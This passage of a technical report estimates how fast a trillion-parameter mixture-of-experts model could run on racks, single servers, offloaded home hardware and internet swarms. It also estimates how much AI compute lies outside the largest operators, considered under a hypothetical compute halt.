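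Measured results show a similar trade-off. In tests that Morph relays, DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200s served 64 simultaneous requests at 40 tokens per second each, or 2,560 in total, compared with 216 for the single request on B300s. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* shows the two chips performing almost equally on this model, at about 250 output tokens per second per GPU when each user gets 75 tokens per second.

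The effect is larger on a full rack. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes results that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, published for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 rack. With five requests at a time, the rack produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 per user. Total output rose 61-fold, while each user's speed fell to a fifth. The time within which nine in ten users got their first token rose from 0.2 to 9.2 seconds.

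Epoch AI calculates that a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 gains throughput from serving more users at once, up to about 870 users with prompts of 8,000 tokens each, or about 130 with prompts of 25,000 tokens. Beyond that limit, the arithmetic takes longer than reading from memory, and extra users only slow each other down. AI agents tend to have long prompts, which include files and earlier steps, so they benefit less from batching than ordinary chat does.

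#### Why a rack beats nine servers

A 72-GPU rack has as many GPUs as nine servers, but each server would hold and read its own full copy of the weights, while the rack can spread one copy over all 72 GPUs. With 256 users, each GPU in the rack reads about 21 GB per pass instead of 193 GB. By the earlier estimates, each of those users would get about 72 tokens per second, a speed a single server could offer to only two users. At that speed, the rack would produce about 14 times as many tokens per GPU.

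SemiAnalysis measured a smaller advantage in practice. In its *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, at 72 tokens per second per user, a GPU in a GB300 rack handled 19,064 tokens per second, 4.7 times the 4,015 a B200 handled. These totals count input as well as output, and the test replays real coding-agent sessions in which the server has already cached most of each prompt, so the figures can't be compared with the output speeds above.

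A rack isn't always faster, either. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* (2026) reports that, at 50 tokens per second per user, the older GB200 rack handled 4,579 tokens per second per GPU, while B300s without the rack handled 6,083. Both tests date from August 2026, soon after K3's release, and better software may since have changed which setup is faster.

The advantage also shrinks when there are few users. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports tests of both kinds of hardware. According to a summary of the results on the forum SemiWiki, very small batches at high speed stay within a single group of eight GPUs, so they make little use of the rack's wider links.

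#### Minimum and recommended hardware

Eight B300s are enough to run K3, although its model card, as quoted by Spheron, recommends a "supernode configuration with 64 or more accelerators." Spheron dismisses the recommendation as a footnote and reports running K3.1 Pro, a successor with files of the same size, on a single eight-B300 server. Umans, which serves K3 commercially, agrees on the minimum in *Kimi K3 from day zero* but says that useful production setups are larger.

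The recommendation makes sense for a company that sells tokens. With 64 or more linked accelerators, it can spread the model's experts across them and run prefill on separate machines, so that long prompts don't interrupt other users' answers. Davies and colleagues note that DeepSeek served its V3 model with ten times as many machines for decode as for prefill, a ratio that a single server can't reproduce.

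Someone who wants one copy for private use can ignore all of this and pay more per token. SemiAnalysis lists rental prices of $2.52 per B300 per hour from a neocloud and $3.00 at retail, so an eight-GPU server costs $20–24 an hour. If a halt removed every large rack, operators would serve fewer K3 agents per chip, but one agent on one server would run about as fast as before.

### What operations per second leave out

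Counting hardware in H100-equivalents hides most of these differences. By peak 8-bit operations, a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s. An H200 counts as one because it has the same processor, even though it has more and faster memory.

The measured difference is much larger. In a test with prompts of 2,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, vLLM's developers got 20.8 times as much output from a GB300 as from an H200. They attribute this to the GB300's ability to calculate in four bits, which makes its peak computing speed 7.5 times that of the older generation, and to its having twice the memory and nearly twice the bandwidth.

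The difference is even larger for AI agents. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, replays recorded coding sessions to find the largest number of agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GPU on the GB300 rack and 1.4 per GPU on the H200. That is about 4,100 agents for a full rack and 11 for a server with eight H200s, where the model's weights leave little memory for the agents' caches.

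Dividing these ratios by 2.5 suggests that a count of 8-bit operations understates the GB300's advantage over an H200 by a factor of about 8 in vLLM's test and 16 in NVIDIA's. The error should be larger for an H100, which has less memory. NVIDIA has an interest in making its newest product look good, but vLLM's test also suggests a large understatement.

Epoch AI built its Inference Performance Index to correct for this. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces the index, which compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by operations, and uses the GB300 as the unit instead of the H100. Li uses this index and data on chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, and finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6, while its 8-bit computing power grew by a factor of only 2.6.

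If the largest operators own most of the new racks and smaller operators have more of the older servers, then switching off the largest operators in a halt removes a larger share of the capacity to run agents than of H100-equivalents. This applies only to busy systems. For one user, speed depends on memory bandwidth, and a GB300 has only 2.4 times as much as an H100.

### Running the experts from ordinary memory

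An owner without a large GPU server can try offloading, which keeps part of the model in ordinary memory instead of GPU memory. This suits mixture-of-experts models because they divide neatly between the two.

The experts, about 1,446 GB in K3's case, go into ordinary memory, while the shared parts and the KV cache stay on the GPU. For each layer, the GPU computes how the new token relates to the earlier text and picks 16 experts. The main processor (CPU) then runs those experts directly from ordinary memory and sends the result back to the GPU. Only short vectors cross the PCIe connection, so its speed hardly matters.

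Moving the experts to the GPU instead would be much slower. Davies and colleagues observe that a server that streams weights from ordinary memory during decode is limited to PCIe bandwidth. For K3, copying 26 GB of experts over PCIe 5.0 would take 0.4 seconds per token. A fast solid-state disk is slower still, at perhaps 14 GB/s, so reading the experts from disk would take almost two seconds per token, or about half an hour for a 1,000-token answer.

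On the two-socket DDR4 server, reading 26 GB takes about 0.06 seconds at full bandwidth, which limits speed to about 16 tokens per second before counting the GPU's computing time. A dense model of the same size would require reading all 1,561 GB for each token, which would take almost four seconds. The saving depends on fitting K3's shared parts in GPU memory. At 16 bits per parameter, they take up 110 GB, more than any gaming card has. At 4.5 bits, they take up about 31 GB and fit on two 24 GB cards.

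#### Measured and promised speeds

A post on Moonshot AI's discussion page for K3 proposes such a machine, with two older AMD server processors, 1.5 TB of DDR4 and two used 32 GB GPUs. The writer expected it to run at 3–6 tokens per second and cost $6,230–9,150, but had not built it. Other users doubted both estimates. One said a used 128 GB DDR4 module costs about $1,800, which would bring the memory alone to over $21,000.

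Another commenter tested a much smaller model on a similar server with two Intel processors and two RTX 3090 gaming cards. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 13 billion active parameters compressed to about two bits each, produced about 15 tokens per second on the processors alone and 30 with the gaming cards. The processor-only speed was roughly 15% of what the memory bandwidth should allow, even after the commenter had rewritten much of the software. Programs based on KTransformers, a framework from Tsinghua University for splitting models between CPU and GPU, had reached barely 10 tokens per second on this kind of machine with both cards.

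If K3 also got 15% of the bandwidth, it would produce about two tokens per second with the shared parts on GPUs, and at most one without GPUs. That is slower than the speed claimed in the original post, but not drastically.

#### Long prompts

Prefill slows down far more than decode, because even a short prompt uses nearly all the experts and every token adds arithmetic, the kind of work CPUs are worst at. The commenter's server processed prompts at about 50 tokens per second, so an 8,000-token prompt would take about 160 seconds. In the tests that Morph relays, B300s running the much larger V4 Pro returned the first token for a prompt of that length in 0.35 seconds.

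K3 has eight times as many active parameters as V4 Flash. At the same rate of arithmetic, the server would process about six tokens of a K3 prompt per second, so a 10,000-token prompt would take almost half an hour.

Sending the experts to the GPU does help here, since one transfer can serve thousands of tokens. But moving 1,446 GB through two older PCIe 3.0 slots, at 16 GB/s each, takes at least 45 seconds. The GPUs in the post couldn't load a 10,000-token prompt in the post's claimed 8–12 seconds. The KV cache shortens the wait in a long session, because the model has to read only what is new. An agent that keeps opening files and web pages would still spend most of its time waiting.

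#### Smaller trillion-parameter models

Kimi K2.6 is easier to run this way because it has 32 billion active parameters and 594 GB of weights. It might reach about five tokens per second on the same DDR4 server. Apple's Mac Studio is another candidate, because its processor and GPU share one pool of memory. The M3 Ultra version came with up to 512 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 819 GB/s. K2.6 would fit if compressed to about 3.5 bits per parameter, and its maximum speed would be almost 60 tokens per second. The Mac's GPU does much less arithmetic per second than a data-center chip, so long prompts would be slow to process there too.

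How much the slowness matters depends on the task. Current models often write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering a hard question. At two tokens per second, 20,000 tokens take almost three hours, and K3 would write about 170,000 tokens in a day. An eight-B300 server at 200 tokens per second would write 170,000 tokens in under 15 minutes.

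## Can the model be split across machines on the internet?

Owners whose machines are each too small for Kimi K3 could split its layers across their machines and run it together as a swarm. Every token would then have to travel between those machines. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) puts many home connections at 20–500 megabits per second (Mbps), 500 to 2,000 times slower than typical links within a cluster. How usable K3 would be depends mainly on how many of these connections each token has to cross, which depends on how much of the model each machine can hold.

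### The time for one token

Swarms use pipeline parallelism because each machine sends its result on only once per token, whereas tensor parallelism would need all 279 exchanges. Each machine's run of layers is a stage, and each transfer to the next machine is a hop. For a single request:

time per token = sum over all stages of (computing time + network delay + data sent ÷ bandwidth)

The times add up because only one stage can work on a given token at a time, and the model can't start the next token until it has the previous one as input. Dividing the layers among more machines therefore leaves the total computing time about the same, but every extra machine adds a network delay.

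A 100 Mbps connection sends one of K3's 14 KB vectors in just over a millisecond. The network delay is much longer, perhaps 30 milliseconds between two places on the same continent. It comes from the distance and the equipment along the route, so a faster connection barely reduces it.

### A few large pieces or many small ones

The table shows only the network delay, at 30 milliseconds per hop, including the hop that returns the finished token to the start of the chain. A reasoning model might write 50,000 tokens on one hard problem.

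| How the owners divide K3 | Delays per token | Network delay per token | Delay for 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three servers with eight H100s each | 3 | 0.09 seconds | 1.3 hours |
| 56 home GPUs, weights divided evenly | 56 | 1.7 seconds | 23 hours |
| 93 home GPUs, one layer each | 93 | 2.8 seconds | 39 hours |
| Experts spread over the internet, two exchanges per layer | 184 | 5.5 seconds | 77 hours |

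The three servers would be quite usable. If they reach the fraction of memory bandwidth that Epoch AI found in practice, computing adds about 0.02 seconds per token, so K3 would write about nine tokens per second. Each of Lambda's 32 users got roughly the same speed from two servers in a single data center.

The row with 56 home GPUs is optimistic. The 56 RTX 5090s have enough memory in total, with about 28 GB of weights on each 32 GB card, but a layer of K3 takes up about 17 GB, so each card can hold only one complete layer. Software that divides a model only between layers, such as the Mesh LLM program that McKelvey describes, would need almost one card per layer. Compressing the experts to three bits would reduce a layer to about 13 GB, so two layers would fit on a card and 47 cards would be enough. Quantization therefore also makes the model faster in a swarm, with a delay of 1.4 seconds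 per token on 47 cards.

Spreading the experts over the internet is the worst arrangement. In each of 92 layers, one machine has to send the token's vector to the machines that hold the 16 chosen experts, then wait for the slowest to reply. Uploading 16 copies per layer at 100 Mbps would add almost a second per token.

An experiment with an older system supports this reasoning. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) tested Petals, a program that lets volunteers run large models jointly. They ran BLOOM, a dense model with 176 billion parameters, on three A100 GPUs, an older data-center type, and then on the same GPUs divided into 12 virtual servers. In both setups, they raised the round-trip delay on simulated 100 Mbps links from under 5 to 100 milliseconds. The time per token rose from 0.60 to 0.81 seconds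 with three servers, and from 0.81 to 1.75 seconds with 12. Both increases work out to 0.07–0.08 seconds per server, as one would expect if each stage adds a fixed delay.

So how much of the model each owner can hold matters more than how far apart the owners are. Three servers in three cities could run K3 at reading speed, while dozens of gaming PCs in the same region would need a day or more for one long answer.

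PCs with a lot of ordinary memory might do better than gaming cards alone. A PC with 128 GB could keep the experts of seven layers in that memory and the shared parts on its GPU, so 14 such PCs could hold K3. The network would add 0.4 seconds of delay per token. Running the experts from ordinary memory would be slow, so the total might be 0.8 to 2.5 seconds per token, depending on how well the software uses the memory's bandwidth.

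### K3's extra traffic between stages

K3 has to send more than one vector per hop because it uses attention residuals. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next layer needs only that total. K3's layers can also use results from much earlier layers. Raschka explains in *Attention Residuals* that these results are for the same token, so a later machine can't already have them in its cache, and earlier machines have to send them with each new token.

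The Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026), the paper that introduced the method, limits this traffic by grouping layers into blocks and keeping one vector per block. Each stage still needs the vectors of all completed blocks, the token's initial vector and the running total of the current block. The paper also has machines store the vectors they receive, so they don't have to receive the same one twice. This helps when a token passes through the same machine several times, as it may in a training cluster, but in a swarm a token normally passes through each machine only once.

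SemiAnalysis lists K3's block size as 12, which could mean 12 layers or six. If it means 12, K3 has eight blocks, about the number that *Attention Residuals* recommends. However, the paper's code counts the two halves of a layer separately, and by that count K3 would have 16 blocks of six layers each. The following estimates cover both readings.

| | One vector only | 8 blocks | 16 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
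| Average data per token per hop | 14 KB | 77 KB | 131 KB |
| Data per token on the busiest hop | 14 KB | 129 KB | 244 KB |
| Network time per token, 56 home GPUs at 100 Mbps | 1.7 s | 2.0 s | 2.3 s |
| Network time per token, 56 home GPUs at 20 Mbps | 2.0 s | 3.4 s | 4.6 s |
| Most tokens per second through the busiest hop at 100 Mbps | 870 | 97 | 51 |
| Time for a 100,000-token prompt to cross the busiest hop at 100 Mbps | 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 33 minutes |

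For a single user with a decent connection, the extra vectors make little difference. They matter when home upload speeds are slow, and a great deal when a swarm has many users or long prompts.

### Many requests at once

A swarm that is slow for each user can still produce a lot of text in total by working on many requests at once. If only one vector had to be sent per token, a 100 Mbps link could carry about 870 tokens per second. With 56 home GPUs, each token spends about 1.7 seconds on the network, so it would take about 1,500 simultaneous requests to keep that link full.

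The caches for 1,500 conversations wouldn't fit in the swarm's memory. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), a post by the group behind the serving program SGLang, puts the fixed-size part of each request's cache at about 54 MB on each of eight GPUs, or 430 MB in total. The cache also grows by about 27 KB per token. In a pipeline, each machine stores only the cache for its own layers, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up about 0.7 GB across the whole swarm. At that size, 1,500 conversations would need more than a terabyte, but the 56 cards have only about 230 GB left after loading the weights. They could hold about 320 conversations and produce perhaps 190 tokens per second.

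The attention residuals lower the limit further, to 50–100 tokens per second on the busiest 100 Mbps link. A couple of hundred requests are enough to reach that limit, and their caches fit in memory. With faster connections, memory would again be the constraint.

By the same kind of estimate, an eight-B300 server should produce about 3,000 tokens per second across 256 users. The home swarm would produce only a few percent as many tokens with seven times as many GPUs. That is still 4–8 million tokens a day, which is useful for a job that splits into many independent pieces, such as summarizing a large collection of documents. It would be too slow for one long chain of reasoning, because each request would advance by only about half a token per second.

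Three H100 servers would need far fewer requests to fill a link because each token spends much less time in transit. Their owners would also be more likely to have connections of 1,000 Mbps or more. At 1,000 Mbps, the link could carry about 700–1,200 tokens per second even with the attention residuals.

#### Long prompts

For a long prompt, bandwidth matters more than delay. Each hop carries 1.4 GB for a 100,000-token prompt, assuming one vector per token. At 100 Mbps, each transfer takes about two minutes. If each of the 56 machines waited for the whole prompt before starting, the transfers would take 1.8 hours in total.

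Cutting the prompt into chunks avoids most of that wait, because one machine can work on the second chunk while the next machine works on the first. LMSYS uses this method for K3 inside a data center. In its test on eight GB300s, 91% of the transfer time overlapped with computing. Over the internet, transfers take much longer than computing, so little of the transfer time can overlap with it. But transfers on different hops can still overlap with each other, which cuts the total to roughly the time of the busiest hop.

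With K3's extra vectors, that is 17–33 minutes at 100 Mbps and about 1.5–3 hours at 20 Mbps. Three servers with 1,000 Mbps connections would need only 1–2.5 minutes. This delay occurs once per conversation, but an agent adds about another minute at 100 Mbps each time it opens a new 5,000-token file.

### What swarms have achieved

Developers have measured swarms running models much smaller than K3. For BloomBee, the program that Chen and colleagues built, the table lists the total speed shared by the requests in the tests.

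| System | Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals | BLOOM-176B, 14 servers in Europe and North America | 0.83 tokens/s for one user | 0.18 tokens/s, the best that offloading could theoretically reach |
| Petals | Llama 2 70B, three T4 GPUs, simulated 100 ms round trip | 1.57 tokens/s for one user | 0.14 tokens/s with offloading |
| Parallax | Qwen3-32B, seven gaming cards in separate data centers | 0.40 requests/s | 0.11 requests/s with HexGen |
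| BloomBee | LLaMA-30B, three gaming cards, links slowed to 20 Mbps | 67 tokens/s for 32 requests | about 38 tokens/s with Petals |
| BloomBee | LLaMA-30B, three GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada | 108 tokens/s for 32 requests | 89 tokens/s with Petals |

The first Petals test is the most realistic trial of mixed hardware. It used 14 personal and university servers, four of them behind firewalls, with several types of GPU. They ran BLOOM with 8-bit weights at about a third of the speed of three A100s in one server. Even that server produced only 2.46 tokens per second, well below what its memory bandwidth would allow, so part of the slowness came from the software of the time. Llama 2 with 4-bit weights reached 2.29 tokens per second on the three T4s when the round trip took less than 5 milliseconds.

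Later systems mostly improved how a swarm assigns layers among its machines. Parallax, from Tong and colleagues, uses as few stages as possible and tries to keep each chain within one region. The average delay between its machines was 10 milliseconds, a third of the value assumed here for K3. Its throughput was on average 1.58 times, and at best 3.6 times, that of HexGen, an earlier system for mixed GPUs.

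The BloomBee paper compared LLaMA-30B running with Petals on three RTX 5090s in one data center and on three spread across Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Communication took up 17.8% of the time in the data center and 56.6% over the internet. Each hop carried 416 KB for a batch of 32 requests, or 13 KB per request, which is very close to the size of one K3 vector. K3 would spend a larger share of its time on communication over the same links because it has extra vectors to send.

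BloomBee achieved its largest gain, 1.76 times the throughput of Petals, in the test at 20 Mbps. Chen and colleagues ran that test in one cluster and limited the bandwidth between machines, so the result is better evidence about slow uploads than about long distances. When the machines were far apart, with links of roughly 300–600 Mbps, the gain was 21%.

These gains are also relative to other swarm software, so they don't show that a swarm comes close to a single server. The largest model in the table has a sixteenth of K3's parameters. Lambda has run K3 itself as a pipeline in a test, and Discoverer describes the same arrangement for a Kimi model on two H200 servers. Both used data-center networks, and Discoverer's servers have ten 400-gigabit links each. It is therefore well established that a trillion-parameter model can be divided by layers, but the internet speeds given here for K3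 are calculated, not measured. These calculations leave out lost packets, congestion and badly written software, so real swarms would probably be slower.

### Getting more from each trip

#### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding should suit a swarm because it produces several tokens per trip around the chain. LMSYS trained a small draft model for K3. The main model checks eight positions in each pass, which yields about 2.7 tokens in ordinary chat and 5.0 on math problems. For a single user in a data center, this raised the speed from 113 to 423 tokens per second. vLLM reports a similar gain, from 118 to 370. Counting only network delay, the 56 home GPUs would need about 9 hours instead of 23 to generate 50,000 tokens of chat, and under 5 hours for math.

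The drawback is that every hop then carries data for all eight positions, including those that the main model rejects. Chen and colleagues derive the bandwidth at which this stops being worthwhile. If one leaves out the differences in computing time, it is:

break-even bandwidth ≈ requests × (positions checked − tokens gained) × data per token ÷ ((tokens gained − 1) × network delay)

For one K3 chat, each link would need only 12 Mbps if machines sent a single vector per token. Sending the attention residuals would raise that to about 64 Mbps for eight blocks and 109 Mbps for 16, more than many home connections can upload. With 32 requests at once, each link would need at least 2,000 Mbps. A swarm can use speculative decoding to serve a few users faster or batching to serve many users, but it can't do both on ordinary connections.

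BloomBee's tests show the same conflict. The tests ran LLaMA-30B with 32 requests and a filter that dropped 60% of the draft data before it crossed the internet. Speculative decoding raised throughput by 12.5% at 45,000 Mbps and by 1% at 500 Mbps. At 250 Mbps, it cut throughput from 95 to 75 tokens per second.

#### Compression and fewer hops

Compression shortens transfer time but doesn't reduce network delay. BloomBee's lossless method cut the data per hop by a quarter, from 416 to 313 KB. On a 20 Mbps link, this raised throughput by 18%. Splitting the batch into smaller groups, so that machines could compute and transmit at the same time, raised it by 40%, and combining the two methods raised it by 76%. At 500 Mbps and above, neither made much difference.

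Petals instead rounds the vectors to eight bits, which halves the data. Borzunov and colleagues found no noticeable loss of quality. For K3, rounding would cut the time to transfer a 100,000-token prompt to 9–16 minutes at 100 Mbps. But it would save one user of the 56-card swarm at most 0.3 seconds per token at that bandwidth, because most of the time per token is delay rather than data transfer.

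Removing a network hop reduces both delay and data transfer. BloomBee can move the KV caches into ordinary memory, which frees enough GPU memory to run LLaMA-30B on two cards instead of three. At 20 Mbps, the two cards produced 22% more text than the three. BloomBee may also leave out a machine with useful memory if its connection is too slow.

### When machines drop out

Home machines crash or lose their connection, and their owners take them back to play games. If each machine drops out once a day on average, a chain of 56 loses one about every 26 minutes. An answer that takes 23 hours to generate would be interrupted more than 50 times, and without a way to recover, the swarm would almost never finish it.

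Petals can recover when a server disappears. Each server stores the KV cache for its layers, and the user's computer stores all the inputs to each stage. If a server is lost, the user's computer finds another one with the same layers and sends it the stored inputs. The new server uses them to rebuild the missing cache, and the other stages continue from where they were.

Borzunov and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM on four GPUs in one machine, using simulated failures. With no failures, Petals generated 11.4 tokens per second over a 128-token sequence. When 1% of transfers failed, its speed fell to 3.38 tokens per second, while a system that started over after every failure dropped to 0.18. For 1,024-token sequences at that failure rate, Petals generated 2.17 tokens per second, and the restarting system did not finish within an hour. With no failures, the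 restarting system was about 50% faster than Petals, which the developers attribute to Petals' less mature software.

Recovery would be harder for K3. Rebuilding one stage of a 100,000-token conversation means resending roughly 8–13 GB, which takes 10–18 minutes at 100 Mbps. The user's computer would have to store at least 80 GB of past inputs. If no other machine had the missing layer loaded, a replacement would first have to download that layer's 17 GB of weights, which would take over 20 minutes. A swarm that loses a machine every 26 minutes would then spend most of its time recovering.

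Spare machines for every layer would prevent most of these downloads but roughly double the number of GPUs needed. The spares could serve other requests in the meantime. Parallax assigns each machine that joins to the layers with the least capacity, and it replans the whole swarm if a layer is missing or the load becomes too uneven. Planning for 256 GPUs takes less than 10 milliseconds, so moving the weights is the slow part.

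Large servers have an advantage here too. Three machines that each fail once a day would interrupt the work every eight hours on average, and servers in data centers usually fail less than once a day.

### Do the developers' arguments hold for K3?

McKelvey's pitch is "Run bigger models without buying bigger GPUs," and she also argues that pooling machines gives their owners more control and lower bills. Borzunov and colleagues make a related argument that research groups could share their hardware instead of each struggling with offloading. Both arguments are sound for a model that needs a handful of machines, but for K3 they depend on what the alternative is.

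Swarms have lost much of their advantage over offloading, because offloading suits K3 far better than it suited the dense models that were leading when Petals came out. Petals' developers calculated that offloading a dense 175-billion-parameter model took at least 11 seconds per token. Petals was about ten times faster. But an old server with enough ordinary memory might run K3 at about two tokens per second, which is faster than any of the gaming-card swarms considered here and requires no one else's cooperation. The swarm would still read long prompts faster. It could process 50–100 tokens per second at 100 Mbps, compared with perhaps six for the old server.

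Using gaming cards saves money only for people who already own them. Chen and colleagues price a rented RTX 5090 at $0.56 an hour, so 56 of them would cost about $31 an hour and 93 about $52. A server with eight B300s costs $20–24 an hour and would run K3 more than a hundred times as fast for a single user, so anyone who can rent the server has no reason to rent the cards. After a halt, though, such servers might be scarce or closely watched, while people would still have gaming cards at home.

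Chen and colleagues make more modest claims about swarms than McKelvey does. They aim for high total output rather than quick answers, and suggest uses such as processing large sets of documents overnight. K3 on home GPUs could do some of that work if the documents were short. Users would also have to trust the owner of every machine in the chain, since each machine handles data derived from the users' text. Borzunov and colleagues list this as a limitation of Petals.

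Splitting a model over the internet looks much more useful for server owners. An eight-H100 server has less than half the memory that K3's weights need, and an eight-H200 server has about 70%. Either owner alone would have to compress the model heavily or offload part of it. Two owners of eight-H200 servers in different cities could together run K3 as published over ordinary business internet connections, with a network delay of about 0.06 seconds per token.

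## How many accelerators lie outside the largest operators?

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI accelerators with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Everyone else owned the other 29%, about 5.8 million H100-equivalents.

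Most of that 5.8 million isn't long-tail capacity, because it includes xAI, a leading AI developer, CoreWeave, by far the largest neocloud, and every owner in China. Small owners outside China probably held 1.3–2.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and have about 2–4 million now. Home PCs, which these figures exclude, together have more computing power on paper than all the small owners' data-center chips, but few have enough memory to help run a frontier-scale model.

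### How Epoch AI arrives at its figures

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI uses financial data to estimate how many there are. For Nvidia, it divides AI chip revenue by estimated prices, then checks the result against the few shipment numbers Nvidia has disclosed.

Epoch AI then divides the chips among owners. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. Analysts have estimated how that half splits between companies, and those estimates can be checked against the companies' own investment figures. For example, analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024. Epoch AI raised this to about 13% for 2025, because at 11% Nvidia's share of Meta's investment would have fallen just as Meta was spending heavily on AI.

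Hyperscalers also pay less per chip than other buyers, so their share of the chips is larger than their share of the revenue. If they make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, then:

chips per dollar, relative to the market average = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With half the market and a discount of 5–10%, a hyperscaler gets 3–6% more chips per dollar than the average price implies.

By this method, the hyperscalers own about 60% of the computing power of Nvidia's chips. Their share of all AI chips is higher because Google and Amazon also design their own (TPUs and Trainium), which they kept for their own data centers through 2025.

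#### How wrong the figures could be

Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the estimate. Epoch AI has also made some large corrections. In January 2026, it raised its estimate of Google's TPU computing power by 36%. In March, it cut its count of one Amazon chip from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after finding better data.

The remainder is less certain than the total because it is calculated by subtracting the big owners' chips, so any error in their figures carries over to it. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, which had added about 1 million H100-equivalents to the "Other" category. That was 5% of the world total, but equal to about a sixth of the 5.8 million. If the hyperscalers' true share were five percentage points higher or lower than 71%, the remainder would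 be 4.8 or 6.8 million.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If the same 29% lay outside the hyperscalers, that would be about 5 million.

These totals count chips sold, some of which were still in transit or waiting for electricity. Epoch AI estimates that 12–16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. The totals also include chips that have since been retired, but sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the stock.

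### Bringing the total up to date

The world's stock of AI chips reached about 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. Epoch AI's sales figures imply a stock of about 12 million in mid-2025, and Li estimates that it grew 2.6-fold over the next year.

Projecting from quarterly sales gives the same total, partly because both calculations use the same sales data. Sales were about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, or 26% per quarter. That gives about 5.0 million and 6.3 million for the first two quarters of 2026. At that rate, the total would have passed 45 million by early December. If installation takes one or two quarters, about 30–37 million would be running now, so the mid-2026 sales total is a reasonable, slightly cautious estimate of working hardware.

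The latest ownership shares date from the end of 2025, and the evidence on how they have changed since is mixed. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about 25% of what the growth trend predicts for all chips in that quarter. Google may not keep all of those TPUs, since Anthropic planned to buy a large number in 2026.

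If the hyperscalers still own 71%, about 9 million of the 31 million H100-equivalents belong to others. A hyperscaler share between 65% and 75% would leave 8–11 million.

### Who owns the other 29%

Epoch AI estimates some of the remaining owners separately. The rest of this breakdown, for the end of 2025, comes from subtraction.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 million |
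| Chinese owners | 1.7–3.0 million |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million |
| xAI | 0.55 million |
| Tesla | 0.12 million |
| Other neoclouds, firms, universities and state projects | 1.3–2.6 million |

According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia chips provide just over 60% of the world's AI computing power, or about 12 million of the 20 million. Epoch AI attributes roughly a quarter of Nvidia's total, about 3 million, to owners it doesn't estimate individually. This 3 million includes Tesla's chips and chips smuggled into China. Subtracting both leaves 1.3–2.6 million for everyone in the last row.

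The other 8 million H100-equivalents come from non-Nvidia chips. The hyperscalers' total is 14.2 million, so they must own about 7 million of these. The remaining million is probably mostly Huawei's Ascend chips, which Epoch AI assigns entirely to Chinese customers.

#### Chinese owners

Nvidia officially sold about 400,000 H100-equivalents to Chinese customers, mostly in chips that it had weakened to comply with U.S. export rules. The U.S. has since approved exports of the stronger H200, but Nvidia had not shipped any by January 2026.

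Smugglers brought in another 300,000 to 1.6 million chips in 2024 and 2025, possibly more than Nvidia supplied through official sales. Most of these chips seem to have passed through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies. One U.S. indictment accuses employees of the server maker SuperMicro of diverting at least $500 million worth of Nvidia servers.

Adding the Huawei chips to these figures brings China's total to 1.7–3.0 million. Epoch AI's study of chip imports, which used customs records, reached a similar number. It found that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022, or 2 million out of 20 million, has ended up in China.

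Whether this hardware would keep running depends mainly on the Chinese government. If it joined a halt, it could probably enforce the halt at large Chinese companies about as easily as the U.S. could at American ones. Smuggled chips would be harder to find, since their owners have good reason not to report them.

#### CoreWeave and xAI

CoreWeave's total is one of the better-supported figures because the company publishes its electrical capacity, which was 850 megawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, has about 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave would have about 734,000. Epoch AI's fuller model gives 781,000 in operation, and 852,000 including chips waiting for power. CoreWeave expected to double its capacity to about 1.7 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the Abilene ratio.

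xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 at its two Colossus sites in Memphis, Tennessee. It planned to expand the second site alone to around 1.4 million.

#### Everyone else

CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the U.S. and Europe combined. If so, those 15 together had less than 0.85 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That would leave at least 0.4 million, and perhaps 1.7 million or more, in the hands of smaller or non-Western neoclouds, ordinary firms, universities and state projects.

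Government-backed projects may own a large part of the capacity outside the largest operators. Nvidia said that "sovereign AI", its term for projects that build a country's own AI capacity, made up 15% of its data-center revenue in 2025. The world's AI computing power roughly tripled that year, so Nvidia sold about 8 million H100-equivalents, and 15% of that is about 1.2 million. Companies own most of these projects, and many of them are neoclouds outside the U.S. But governments that helped pay for the hardware or arrange the permits would know where it is.

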